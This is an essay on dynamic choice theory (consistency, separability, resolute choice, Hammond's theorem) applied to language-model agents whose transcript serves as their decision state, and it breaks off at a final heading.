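# Language-model agents, dynamic consistency and the transcript as the state of a decision

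## What does it mean for a language model's choices to be consistent over time?

Dynamic choice theory is a branch of decision theory, studied in both philosophy and economics, that deals with decisions spread out over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) presents its central problem as the possibility that a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each one looks sensible. For example, a worker who wants a decent retirement plans to save, but prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence whenever a chance to save comes close. These lapses together defeat the plan, even though no single one matters much.

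Language-model agents also make long series of choices. A language model is a program that takes in a text and produces a continuation of it. It becomes an agent when it is connected to tools, so that some of its output takes effect as actions. It runs a command or pays a bill, reads the result, and chooses again. Unlike a human, such an agent receives its past as text. Whoever runs the agent can copy, edit or omit that text, and so can put the same question to the same model with and without that past. The answers sometimes differ. Whether that makes the model inconsistent depends on which of decision theorists' exact definitions of "consistent" is used.

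### Trees, plans and two conditions on choice

Theorists draw a sequence of decisions as a decision tree. The agent picks a branch at each choice node, luck determines the branch at each chance node, and the outcomes are at the tips.

For example, an agent can pay 80 to run a pilot project that has a 50% chance of success, with success worth 200. If the pilot fails, the agent can stop or pay 20 more for a second attempt with a 30% chance of bringing in 50. The decision tree has two choice nodes, one before the pilot and one after it fails.

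A plan, which economists often call a strategy, fixes what the agent will do at every choice node it might reach. Each plan gives a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Gul and Lantto (1990) point out in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* that one can therefore treat the whole tree as a single choice among lotteries. The pilot offers three such lotteries.

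| Plan | Possible net results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Do not start | 0 for certain | 0 |
| Start, and stop if the pilot fails | +120 (50%) or −80 (50%) | +20 |
| Start, and continue if the pilot fails | +120 (50%), −50 (15%) or −100 (35%) | +17.5 |

The expected value is the average of the results, each weighted by its probability. The last two plans differ in value only because of the node after failure. Continuing there costs 20 and brings in 0.3 × 50 = 15 on average, a loss of 5. The agent reaches that node half the time, so planning to continue lowers the whole plan's expected value by 2.5. These calculations assume that the agent cares only about expected money, which will matter a good deal below.

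The first of the two conditions is dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a point in the tree, it chooses what it earlier preferred to do there. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, describes this as agreement between someone's preferences over plans and their preferences once the situation they planned for has arrived. The retirement saver fails this test. So does an agent that prefers, when it pays for the pilot, to stop if the pilot fails, but then carries on after the failure. The condition does not require the plan to be good. An agent that wanted from the outset to make the second attempt, and makes it, is dynamically consistent even though it is 2.5 worse off on average.

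Separability is a different condition, which requires an agent to choose at each point only by what it can still reach from there. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls it Decision-Tree Separability and states it as a rule about rationality, that parts of the tree the agent can no longer reach do not affect which of its options are rational. The economist Peter Hammond calls it consequentialism, a word moral philosophers use for something else. Suppose we cut the pilot's tree just above the last choice node and discard the top. The small tree that remains has one decision, whether to pay 20 for a 30% chance of 50. A separable agent makes the same choice there as it would at the matching node of the large tree. Gul and Lantto define the condition in nearly these terms, as a choice at a final node that does not depend on the tree around it.

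A separable agent may remember everything and use what it remembers to work out what its remaining options are worth. But it must treat two sets of options the same if they are worth the same to it and differ only in how it reached them. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* reads too much into separability by taking it to mean that the agent has no memory. Not everyone accepts that rational agents must be separable. Gul and Lantto report the economist Mark Machina's view that a person can reasonably count a risk they have already run as something they have borne, even if nothing came of it.

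Separability matters in practice because of money pumps. A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. In Gustafsson's opening case, a professor prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. He pays a dean 20 dollars for each of three swaps and ends up with the contract he started with.

### How a language-model agent chooses

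A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally stay fixed while the model works as an agent, but the transcript changes from one step to the next. The transcript is the text the model receives when it chooses, and it contains instructions, earlier messages, and the model's own past actions and their results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, runs through. The software around the model combines the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, appends the request and its output to the text, and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model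 returns a final answer. Each text is an exact prefix of the next, so within an ordinary run the transcript only grows.

In symbols, let C be the transcript at some step, θ the weights, and π the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action a. Then one turn of the loop is

a ~ π_θ( · | C), followed by C′ = C + (a, o),

where "~" means that the software draws the action at random according to those probabilities, o is the result that comes back, and C′ is the next transcript. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOCR*, use almost the same notation, with the task instruction written separately from the history of observations and actions. A rule of this kind, from histories to probabilities of actions, is what engineers call a policy. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, spell out two further steps that the short formula hides: one piece of software has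 to write the history down as text before the model can read it, and another has to extract an action from whatever text the model produces. They argue that popular additions such as step-by-step reasoning or a scratchpad alter those two steps and leave the basic type alone. The agent is still a map from histories to probabilities of actions.

Several things follow that are not true of people. The model itself carries nothing over from one call to the next. Codex sends requests that are stateless, meaning that the server needs no stored record of the earlier ones, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default for its Claude models, with the developer sending the full conversation every time. For such an agent to "remember" that it spent 80 is for the transcript to contain a line recording the payment. (A file on disk can hold a record too, but it can only influence the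 model's choice after something from it enters the transcript.)

The line can also be false. Anthropic tells developers that they may write the model's earlier messages, so an experimenter can give a model a past in which it paid for a pilot that never existed. This helps researchers study how a past affects a choice, because no one can give a human subject a false past so easily.

Because the software draws actions at random, the same transcript can lead to different actions on different runs. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that some of this randomness persists in commercial services even at the setting meant to remove it. Comparing a single run from each of two transcripts therefore proves very little. Saying that a model "continues" with one transcript and "stops" with another means that its probability of continuing differs between them, and testing that takes repeated runs.

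Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. When a transcript approaches that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter text, which complicates the idea that the agent can see its whole past.

### One choice, two verdicts

In the pilot project, the agent pays the 80, the pilot fails, and the transcript records both facts along with the offer of a second attempt. The model pays the extra 20. Someone then opens a fresh context, a new session whose transcript contains only the present question, and again offers the model a 30% chance of 50 for 20. This time the model declines.

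This choice is history-dependent, meaning that it differs between two points with the same remaining options and chances because their pasts differ. The example is invented, but *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a real model, which chose one action 94 percent of the time when it couldn't see its earlier picks and 55 percent of the time when it could.

The argument for calling the model inconsistent is that the agent has the same two options after the failure as in the fresh context, on the same terms. The 80 is gone whichever it chooses. When asked about the options on their own, the model declined, which has the higher expected value, so when it continues after the failure it gives up 5 in expectation and gets nothing in return. Business and economics textbooks call this the sunk cost fallacy and teach that money you cannot recover should not influence what you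 do next. Gustafsson extends the rule from lost money to lost opportunities. He argues that once the chance to have kept something for free has passed, it is irrational to go on caring about that chance for its own sake.

The defence begins from the formula, in which the model is a function of the transcript. Here the model received two different transcripts, so its different outputs are not a contradiction. Some respectable theory treats choosers this way. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the full history as the state and treats the physical situation as something separate and smaller that can be determined from the history. The theory can therefore compare evaluations of the same future plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one, and the two may differ without breaking its rules.

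A defender can also explain why someone might want the past to count. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* argues that people, as social creatures, reasonably care what story others could tell about them, and that continuing a project can preserve a story in which the earlier effort was not a misfortune. If this is a reason to continue, it is a reason for people with reputations to look after. The mere fact that two transcripts differ doesn't show whether a language model has any such concern, since an extra blank line would also make them differ.

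### Two things that go by the name of "state"

Both verdicts lean on a claim about the agent's state, and they are not talking about the same state.

The *decision state* is everything that an agent's choice depends on. For a language-model agent with fixed weights, the obvious candidate is the whole transcript, including the wording and order of its lines. The *payoff-relevant state* is everything that the value of the remaining options depends on, by some stated standard of value. If the standard is expected money, the payoff-relevant state after the failed pilot consists of a price of 20, a 30% chance and a prize of 50, and does not include the 80.

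Game theorists have a precise version of the second idea, called a Markov strategy. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines it as a strategy in which a player's choices depend only on payoff-relevant past events. To identify those events, one sorts all possible histories into the fewest groups such that the histories within each group leave the player with the same decision problem. The model in the example does not follow a Markov strategy, because it treats "Paid 80, pilot failed, second attempt on offer" and "second attempt on offer" differently even though they belong to the same group.

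The past can legitimately become part of the payoff-relevant state. Suppose that whoever paid for the first pilot gets a discount of 10 on the second attempt. Continuing now costs 10 and is worth +5, so the earlier payment matters financially, and a fresh context that omits the discount no longer describes the same options. Or suppose that nobody has told the agent the chance of success. Then a failed pilot is evidence about the next one, and an agent that lowers its estimate after reading about the failure is only learning. Hill's framework allows for such evidence by separating the factors that fix the payoffs from the signals a person receives about them, which don't directly affect any payoff. The pilot example deliberately rules out both cases by stating the same price, chance and prize in both transcripts.

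Chattopadhayay and Halder show how the two kinds of state differ for language models even when the task is to learn. In the problems they consider, the agent cannot see the true condition of the world and has to infer it from observations. A classical result holds that an ideal agent in such a problem needs only its current belief, meaning the probability it should assign to each possible condition given what it has seen. If two test reports on the pilot, one good and one bad, carry the same weight whichever comes first, either order should leave the agent with the same belief. But the two orders produce different texts, and the text is the model's input. Differences in order, length, formatting or leftover reasoning will in general shift the model's probabilities, even though nothing relevant to the payoffs has changed.

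Their remedy is to compute the belief in a separate program and show the model only that belief, not the raw history. The decision state then contains only payoff-relevant information. On two test problems, the agent earned more and chose more consistently. The method requires someone to supply the environment's probabilities in advance, and its theoretical guarantee no longer holds if the model is also given the raw history, as most agents in use today are.

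The defence is right that the decision state differed, but this doesn't show that the choice was fine, because the model may have had no reason to respond to the difference. The accusation is right that the payoff-relevant state was the same if the standard is expected money, but nobody has yet shown that this is the model's own standard, so it doesn't follow that the model contradicted itself. This hardly matters to a company that runs the agent to earn money, since continuing loses 5 on average whatever the model's standard is. It matters a great deal to a philosopher asking whether the model is irrational by its own standard, and one answer in a fresh context is weak evidence of what that standard is.

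Dynamic consistency compares the model's choice to continue with what it preferred before it paid the 80. Neither transcript records that preference, so we also can't tell from the example whether the model was dynamically consistent. Continuing was consistent if the model had planned all along to make a second attempt, and inconsistent if it had planned to stop.

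## Does letting the past affect a choice mean breaking a plan?

Letting the past affect a choice doesn't necessarily mean breaking a plan. In a standard example from decision theory, an agent keeps its plan by letting the past count and would break it by ignoring the past. The example doesn't work for an agent that cares only about expected money, like the one with the pilot project. It needs an agent with a different but quite ordinary attitude to risk.

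### Two preferences that no utility function fits

Suppose someone prefers 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. In the first pair, the gamble has the higher average (3,200 against 3,000), but they choose the sure 3,000 to avoid a 20% risk of getting nothing. In the second pair, they will probably get nothing either way, so it seems worth accepting a chance of winning that is five percentage points lower for another 1,000.

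The two preferences conflict with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. An agent that follows the theory gives each prize x a utility u(x), which need not be proportional to the money, and ranks lotteries by their average utility. Set u(0) = 0. The first preference then means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000),

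which is the opposite of the second preference. Making the agent more cautious doesn't help, because no function u satisfies both.

Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because dividing both chances in the first pair by four gives the second pair. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden describe it as well attested in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (1998). The pattern violates the independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer lottery A to lottery B, you also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise Q" to "B with probability p, otherwise Q", whatever Q is. In the example, A is the sure 3,000, B is the gamble, p is 25% and Q is nothing.

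### Three agents in one tree

The choices so far have been single ones, but the second pair becomes a decision over time if the agent first faces a draw. The draw has a 75% chance of ending the decision with nothing and a 25% chance of taking the agent to a choice node, where it can choose 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000.

An agent that plans to gamble at the node has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of 4,000. An agent that plans to take the money has a 25% chance of 3,000. So before the draw, the agent compares the second pair of lotteries and prefers to gamble. If it gets through the draw, it faces the first pair.

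Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, follows three kinds of agent through a tree of this shape, with slightly different sums. The tree comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Before the draw, the agent can choose a side deal instead, a lottery that offers a 25% chance of 3,001 and pays 1 otherwise. Whatever happens, this pays 1 more than entering the draw and taking the money. The agent is still assumed to prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to the side deal.

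The *myopic* agent turns down the side deal and enters the draw, planning to gamble. If it reaches the node, it considers only what lies ahead, 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, and takes the sure 3,000. It has broken its plan, even though it had allowed for everything it learned. It would also have been 1 better off in every case if it had accepted the side deal.

The *sophisticated* agent has the same preferences but predicts its own behaviour. It predicts that it would take the money at the node, so it rules out the plan to gamble. Its remaining options are a 25% chance of 3,000 and the side deal, and it chooses the side deal. It breaks no plan, but it gives up the lottery it liked best.

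The *resolute* agent enters the draw planning to gamble, and it gambles if it reaches the node. It would have taken the 3,000 if it had been offered the same two options with no draw beforehand. Its choice is therefore history-dependent in the same sense as that of the model with the pilot project. Of the three agents, only the resolute one both chooses the plan it ranks highest and carries it out.

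| Agent | Before the draw | At the choice node | Lottery it ends up with | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Enters, planning to gamble | Takes 3,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Takes the side deal | Never gets there | 25% chance of 3,001, otherwise 1 | Ranking plans only by their lotteries |
| Resolute | Enters, planning to gamble | Gambles | 20% chance of 4,000 | Separability |

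In the common-ratio tree, the agent's ranking of lotteries stays the same throughout, and the trouble comes from which lotteries it compares at the node. In the cases that economists studied first, the person's preferences change. Lotito retells one of Peter Hammond's examples, about a person considering an addictive drug. The person would most like to take it for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and least wants to become an addict. But once addicted, they will prefer to carry on. A myopic person ends up addicted, a sophisticated one never starts, and a resolute one starts and then stops.

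### Hammond's theorem

An agent that maximises expected utility never has to give up anything in the table's last column. It has the same preference between the money and the gamble whether it is certain to face that choice or has only a one-in-four chance of facing it, so its plan and its later choice agree. Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) showed how hard it is for any other agent to avoid giving something up.

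Gul and Lantto give the result in a compact form: dynamic consistency and separability together force an agent to maximise expected utility. Their version of consistency requires that in every decision tree the agent follows a plan whose lottery comes top in one fixed ranking of lotteries. If the agent is also separable, and its ranking meets two technical conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q exactly when

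Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where p(x) is the chance that lottery p gives prize x.

The common-ratio tree contains the core of the proof. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 over the gamble when it faces only those two options. By separability, it also takes 3,000 at the node inside the tree. By consistency, its choice in the tree must produce the lottery it ranks highest, so it must rank a 25% chance of 3,000 above a 20% chance of 4,000. The same reasoning works for any two lotteries, any chance of reaching the node and any consolation prize, which gives the independence axiom. Independence then leads to a utility function by a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

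The result uses several further assumptions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its comparisons never run in a circle.
- It prefers a lottery that gives better chances of better prizes.
- Its ranking is continuous, which rules out giving one prize absolute priority. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, describes an agent that always maximises its chance of the best prize and looks at the second-best only to break ties. This agent satisfies independence, but no utility function represents it.
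- The conditions hold in every possible finite tree, including trees that no one will ever face.
- The agent reduces compound lotteries, so that a 25% chance of an 80% chance counts as a 20% chance and nothing else about the two stages matters.

The argument depends heavily on the last assumption. Someone who dislikes suspense, or who doesn't think of two draws as one, could take the money at the node and still prefer a one-off 20% chance of 4,000, without ever having planned to gamble in the tree. Lotito concludes that anyone with common-ratio preferences must give up reduction, dynamic consistency or separability. Experimenters, including Nebout and Dubois (2014) in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, have tested people on the three separately.

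The sophisticated agent also gives up a form of reduction. It would choose the 20% chance of 4,000 if offered as a single lottery, yet it rejects the plan that produces that lottery. This violates Hammond's own principle. As McClennen points out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the principle makes the structure of a tree irrelevant, so two trees offering the same lotteries must lead to the same choice among them.

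Terminology varies between authors. Hammond calls an agent "consistent" if it behaves the same at a node whether we consider the whole tree or only the part that starts there. Others call a similar condition separability. Hammond considers consistency almost a tautology. He argues that an agent at a node faces only the rest of the tree, so an earlier recommendation to do something else has no force. He allows an exception for an agent that remembers making a resolution that matters ethically. In that case, he says, the description of the consequences should include the resolution and whether the agent honoured it.

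### Why a risk that is over might still count

Separability has strong intuitive appeal. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa illustrated this with a version of an older puzzle, the Allais paradox. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and you draw one at nine in the morning. If it is orange, you get some prize Q. If it is white, you can have either 1 million for sure or ten chances in eleven of 5 million. Lotito reports that Raiffa asks two questions. After drawing a white ball, would your choice depend on what Q would have been? And if you had to announce your choice at 8.55, would it differ from the one you'd make at 9.05?

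Answering no to both questions, as most people are inclined to do, commits you to the independence axiom, which rules out the common-ratio preferences as well as the ones Allais described. If those preferences still seem reasonable to you, you have to answer yes to at least one of the questions.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejected separability. He argued that someone whose preferences violate independence has no reason to accept separability, because it is independence applied to a sequence of choices. For such a person, a past risk that came to nothing is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but it is still relevant.

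Lotito shows how this works as a procedure. Let V be the agent's ranking of whole lotteries before the draw. At the node, the agent doesn't compare "3,000" with "an 80% chance of 4,000". It puts back the branch that didn't happen and compares

V(75% nothing; 25% the sure 3,000) with V(75% nothing; 25% the gamble).

These are the two lotteries it compared at the start, and V hasn't changed, so it reaches the same answer and gambles.

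Once V is fixed, so is the agent's choice at every node, and the past can affect that choice only through the chances and prizes of the risks already run. Machina would not defend an agent that gambled because the earlier draw took place on a Tuesday, or because a description of it was longer, unless the agent had cared about Tuesdays or long descriptions from the outset.

Fairness provides the clearest case where something like the lost 75% chance of nothing still counts, even though that chance is over and nobody will gain or lose anything from it. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a decision-maker with one indivisible good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but she prefers to toss a coin because this gives both an equal chance. Suppose the coin favours Bobbie. If she ignores the result, she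 faces the original problem again, so she should want to toss again after every toss and would never give the good away. The sensible choice is to give Bobbie the good because he won the toss, and that choice is history-dependent.

Here the past toss matters because Robbie has had his chance. It is much harder to find such a reason in the money case. One candidate is disappointment or relief at how the draw came out. Gul and Lantto use this idea to define a weaker condition than separability. Under their condition, if the agent's best lottery is still available at a node, and everything else on offer there was also available at the start, that lottery must still be among its best options, because the agent has neither gained nor lost anything from the risk it has run.

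This weaker condition permits the resolute agent's choice in the common-ratio tree. The agent couldn't get 3,000 for sure at the start, so reaching the node has improved its options and the condition doesn't apply. But the condition does rule out the behavior of the fair-minded decision-maker, who could toss again after the first toss but doesn't. Gul and Lantto see the difficulty and reply that such examples depend on fairness and on prizes that can't be split, and so matter less to a theory of rational choice under risk. That may be right, but it is awkward that their condition permits the history-dependent choice that is harder to justify and forbids the one that nearly everybody would make.

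### Does a resolute agent act against what it now wants?

In McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, the agent adopts the plan it judges best at the outset and then deliberately sticks to it, even at points where it would choose differently if it came to them fresh. Lotito treats this as equivalent in substance to Machina's proposal, and the two do lead to the same behaviour in the tree, but they invite different objections. Machina's agent wants to gamble when it reaches the node because its ranking still includes the risk it has borne, and the question is why that risk should count. McClennen's agent can look as if it wants the 3,000 and turns it down out of loyalty to its earlier decision. If so, a defender of the theory has to explain how turning it down can be rational at that point.

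*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) gives the most useful reply by asking which of the agent's preferences define its ends. The paper uses a two-stage version of the Allais paradox, but the argument also applies here. One answer is that only preferences among the lotteries still open to the agent count. By that standard, it should take the 3,000 at the node, and it can rightly abandon the plan because the plan served a ranking of lotteries that are no longer available. Another answer is that preferences among the lotteries open at the beginning still count. At the node, the agent still prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If it gambles, the lottery it has run from the beginning is the first of these, so it is acting on a preference it has now and not merely obeying its past self.

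Hammond's argument relies on both standards, because he uses the first to fault an agent that lets a past risk influence its choice and the second to fault an agent that drops its plan. According to the paper, nobody has given a reason to hold an agent to both. Someone who accepts only the first need not fault the myopic agent, and someone who accepts only the second need not fault the resolute agent.

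The paper presents the second standard as not very plausible and notes that both standards have a serious drawback. If preferences among lotteries count as ends in their own right, someone who loves certainty enough could rationally choose a sure prize that is worse than the alternative in every possible case. Hardly any decision theorist wants to allow that. The paper therefore tries a third standard, by which only final outcomes matter and lotteries are just a means to them.

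An agent that doesn't keep its plans is open to a clear complaint. Suppose that before the draw someone offers, for a fee of 10, to lock in the gamble so that the agent can't change its mind at the node. An agent that foresees its own weakness may well pay. It then ends up with 3,990 or a loss of 10, when gambling at the node without the lock would have left it with 4,000 or nothing, so it is 10 worse off whatever happens. A resolute agent, which keeps its plans, has no use for the lock and doesn't pay for it, so this complaint gives no reason to give up common-ratio preferences. Gustafsson, who thinks a missed opportunity should no longer count for its own sake, still rejects resolute choice.

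Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, takes up the separate question of whether an agent *can* be resolute. He treats the agent at each node as a separate self with its own, purely forward-looking preferences. The selves have some reason to cooperate, since they share a mind and can't bluff one another, but in his procedure each later self vetoes in advance any plan that would cost it more than a fixed amount compared with its best option. Say that at the node the gamble is worth as much to the agent as 2,700 for sure, so that keeping the plan costs the later self 300. If that self is prepared to give up 400, the plan survives, but if it is prepared to give up only 200, it vetoes the plan before the draw and the agent behaves like the sophisticated one. This makes resoluteness a matter of degree, which seems more realistic than assuming that a plan always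 binds or never does.

### Carrying the past forward in the state

Giving up separability also makes decision trees harder to solve. Engineers and economists usually solve them backwards, finding the best choice at each last node, replacing the node with the value of that choice, and repeating until they reach the beginning. This method relies on Bellman's principle, that the remainder of a best plan, from any point the agent reaches by following it, is itself the best plan from that point. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, notes that dynamic consistency and separability together guarantee the principle, and that it fails once a choice can depend on parts of the tree that the agent can no longer reach.

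Risk-sensitive control is the branch of engineering that designs controllers to avoid low total rewards as well as to raise the average. It faces a similar problem and has a neat solution. Suppose a controller works for two rounds and must maximise the chance that its total reward is at least 100. The first round brings 40 or 60, with equal chances. In the second, the controller can take 50 for sure or gamble on equal chances of 70 and nothing.

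After a first round of 60, the sure 50 brings the total to 110 and guarantees success. After a first round of 40, the sure 50 brings the total to only 90, so the controller can succeed only by gambling, which works half the time. Taking the sure reward after 60 and gambling after 40 succeeds 75% of the time. A controller that sees only the second round's options has to treat both cases alike, and it succeeds 50% of the time whichever option it chooses.

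The remedy is to put the reward accumulated so far into the state. Write x for the physical situation, w for the running total, r for the next reward, and u(w) for the value of finishing with a total of w, which in this example is 1 if w is at least 100 and 0 if it isn't. The controller can then work backwards from the final step T:

V_T(x, w) = u(w)

V_t(x, w) = max over actions a of E[ V_{t+1}(x′, w + r) ],

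where x′ is the next situation and E is the average over what chance may do. Step-by-step optimisation is valid again. The controller's choices look history-dependent only to an observer who leaves out the running total. By the standard of finishing with at least 100, that total is part of the payoff-relevant state.

The shape of u determines whether the past affects which option is best. If u is the total, w adds the same amount to every option and can't change which is best. This is why the 80 already spent on the pilot made no difference to an agent that maximised expected money. The past also makes no difference when u(w) = −e^(−kw) for a positive constant k, because it then multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number. For most other functions, the controller needs w to choose the best option.

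The resolute agent in the common-ratio tree needs more in its state than the running total of its winnings. That total is zero when it reaches the choice node, and it is also zero when someone offers it the same two options with no earlier gamble. To distinguish the two cases, its state must include the 75% chance of winning nothing that it faced before the node, even though that outcome didn't happen. If the tree has other choice nodes, the state must also include what the agent would have done at them, because those choices also affect the lottery its plan produces.

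Gul and Lantto identify when an agent can do without this last piece of information. They imagine someone with two equally good plans for getting to work, and no better one. The first is to drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, and the second is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. If this person can decide what to do in the rain without knowing what they'd do in the sun, then driving if it rains and walking if it's sunny must be just as good. Given Gul and Lantto's other assumptions, this property is equivalent to the weaker condition on past risks. It is also equivalent to betweenness, which says that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence, and some preferences that satisfy it show the common ratio effect. So an agent can depart from expected utility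 and still solve each final node without consulting its plans for the others, provided it keeps track of the risk it has run.

A person has to remember all this, but a language-model agent can read it in its transcript. The transcript can contain the terms of the earlier draw, the running total and any plan the model wrote down, which is the information Machina's procedure needs. However, an ordinary log records what happened better than what might have happened. Suppose the transcript reads only "You passed the draw. Take 3,000, or an 80% chance of 4,000?" If the chance of passing was 25%, the two plans gave a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, and the agent in the example gambles. If the chance was 90%, they gave a 72% chance of 4,000 and a 90% chance of 3,000, and the same agent might well take the 3,000. The model can't tell which of these risks it has run unless the transcript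 gives the odds of passing.

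## If the whole transcript is the state, can any choice still be inconsistent?

A controller that has to reach a total of 100 looks inconsistent only if we leave the running total out of its state. Defenders of history-dependent models can make the same argument by counting the whole transcript as the state. But this defence would explain away the apparent inconsistency of every agent whose choices depend on its past, however silly the dependence.

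### When only the end counts

johnswentworth (2024), a writer on the forum LessWrong, proved the result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. An agent moves through a world for a fixed number of steps. At each step it sees the complete state of the world and picks an action, and the state and the action together determine the next state, with no luck involved. Each possible final state has a value, and nothing that happens on the way has any value of its own. The theorem concerns which policies could be the best possible under some assignment of values to final states.

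1. An earlier state is worth as much as the best final state the agent can still reach from it. One can calculate this backwards from the end, as V_t(S) = max V_{t+1}(S′), where S′ ranges over the states that can come directly after S.
2. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest available V.
3. Suppose an optimal agent in state X could move to A or to B, and moves to A. Then V(A) ≥ V(B). Suppose that in another state Y, at the same step, it could also move to either, and moves to B. Then V(B) ≥ V(A), so A and B are worth the same.
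4. If the agent would go on from A to the final state F, and from B to the final state G, then F is worth V(A) and G is worth V(B). So F and G are worth the same too.

If F must have the same value as G, and other choices mean that G must have the same value as H, then all three have equal value. If such equalities connect every final state, the policy fits only values that rank all final states equally, and every policy is optimal under those values. This happens with an agent that could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. It turns down G when in F and F when in G, and does the same for every other pair, so no final state can be better than another. If the equalities leave some final states unconnected, there are values that distinguish between them and still fit the policy.

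The theorem applies even if nobody trades with the agent or tries to exploit it. It also holds approximately when the agent makes small errors. If the agent always comes within ε of the best available value, V(A) and V(B) can differ by at most ε.

The third step still applies to the pilot project, even though the project involves luck and the theorem leaves luck out. If only the money still to come has value, the model can be right both to continue after the failure and to decline in a fresh context only when the two options are worth the same. Continuing is worth 5 less, so the two choices can't both be right.

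### Two doors to the same rooms

A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* applied the theorem to a building with a front door and a side door, each of which leads to both prize rooms, A and B. The agent goes to room A when it enters by the front door and to room B when it enters by the side door. By the third step, this can be optimal only if the rooms are worth the same. If room A is worth 5 and room B is worth 3, the agent loses 2 every time it uses the side door.

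The commenter then included the agent's route in the states and added 3 to the value of every history in which the agent had gone straight ahead. Straight ahead is room A from the front door and room B from the side door.

| | Go to room A | Go to room B |
|---|---|---|
| Came in at the front | 5 + 3 = 8 | 3 |
| Came in at the side | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

The agent behaves exactly as before, but both of its choices are now the best available. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are now separate final states with separate values. The third step requires a pair of states that the agent can reach from both X and Y, and no such pair remains.

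Each version of a growing transcript contains the one before it, so the possible transcripts form a graph whose branches never rejoin. Another commenter noted that the theorem does not constrain the agent on such a graph if the agent always starts in the same place. Only one path leads to each end, so any path the agent takes can be explained by saying that it wanted to reach that end. The agent never faces the same choice twice in a run, so it cannot answer the same choice in two ways.

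This depends on the record being permanent. The same commenter imagined an agent that cares what a ledger of past events will contain on 1 January 2050. If nobody can alter the ledger, caring about its contents amounts to caring about the path. But if the agent can break into it, the agent can do as it likes for 25 years and then rewrite the entries, so different paths lead to the same end again and the theorem applies again.

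### A reward that fits any behaviour

Once histories are the states, a few lines are enough to show that any deterministic policy, meaning one that always does the same thing after the same history, is optimal for some reward. Let h be the complete history so far and π(h) the action that the policy takes after it. Define

R(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Over T steps, an agent that follows π earns T, and an agent that departs from π even once earns at most T − 1. So π is optimal, and every optimal agent behaves as π does.

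*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a similar result for policies that choose based on the current state, which includes policies that choose based on the past if the state contains that past. The proof works for any policy. For example, an agent that makes the second attempt whenever its transcript has an even number of characters, and stops whenever the number is odd, perfectly maximises its own version of R. So someone who shows that a model's choices maximise some reward over transcripts has learned nothing about the model beyond the choices themselves.

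Language models complicate this, because the software draws their actions at random. Suppose that after some history a model continues with probability p and stops otherwise. Write Q(continue) and Q(stop) for the total reward it can expect after each. On average it gets

p × Q(continue) + (1 − p) × Q(stop).

If Q(continue) is larger, the model would do better by always continuing, and if Q(stop) is larger, by always stopping. Sometimes continuing and sometimes stopping is optimal only if the two values are equal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general rule that a policy is optimal if and only if it chooses only among the optimal actions in each state.

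If the two actions tie, every mixture of them is equally good. A reward that fits a model which continues 70% of the time fits one that continues 5% of the time just as well, so it can't explain why a line in the transcript changes the rate from one to the other. Language models also give nearly every possible continuation some probability, however small. If every action has some chance of occurring after every history, all actions must tie, and the only reward that fits is one under which all policies do equally well.

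The natural response is to treat the rarer action as a mistake. Suppose continuing is better by 5. A model that continues 99% of the time loses only 0.05 on average, which we can reasonably call noise. A model that continues 55% of the time loses 2.25, and it is much less clear that it prefers to continue. So the redescription fits any deterministic agent perfectly, but it fits a randomising one only if we call the agent indifferent or treat some of its actions as mistakes.

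### Which parts of the past may count?

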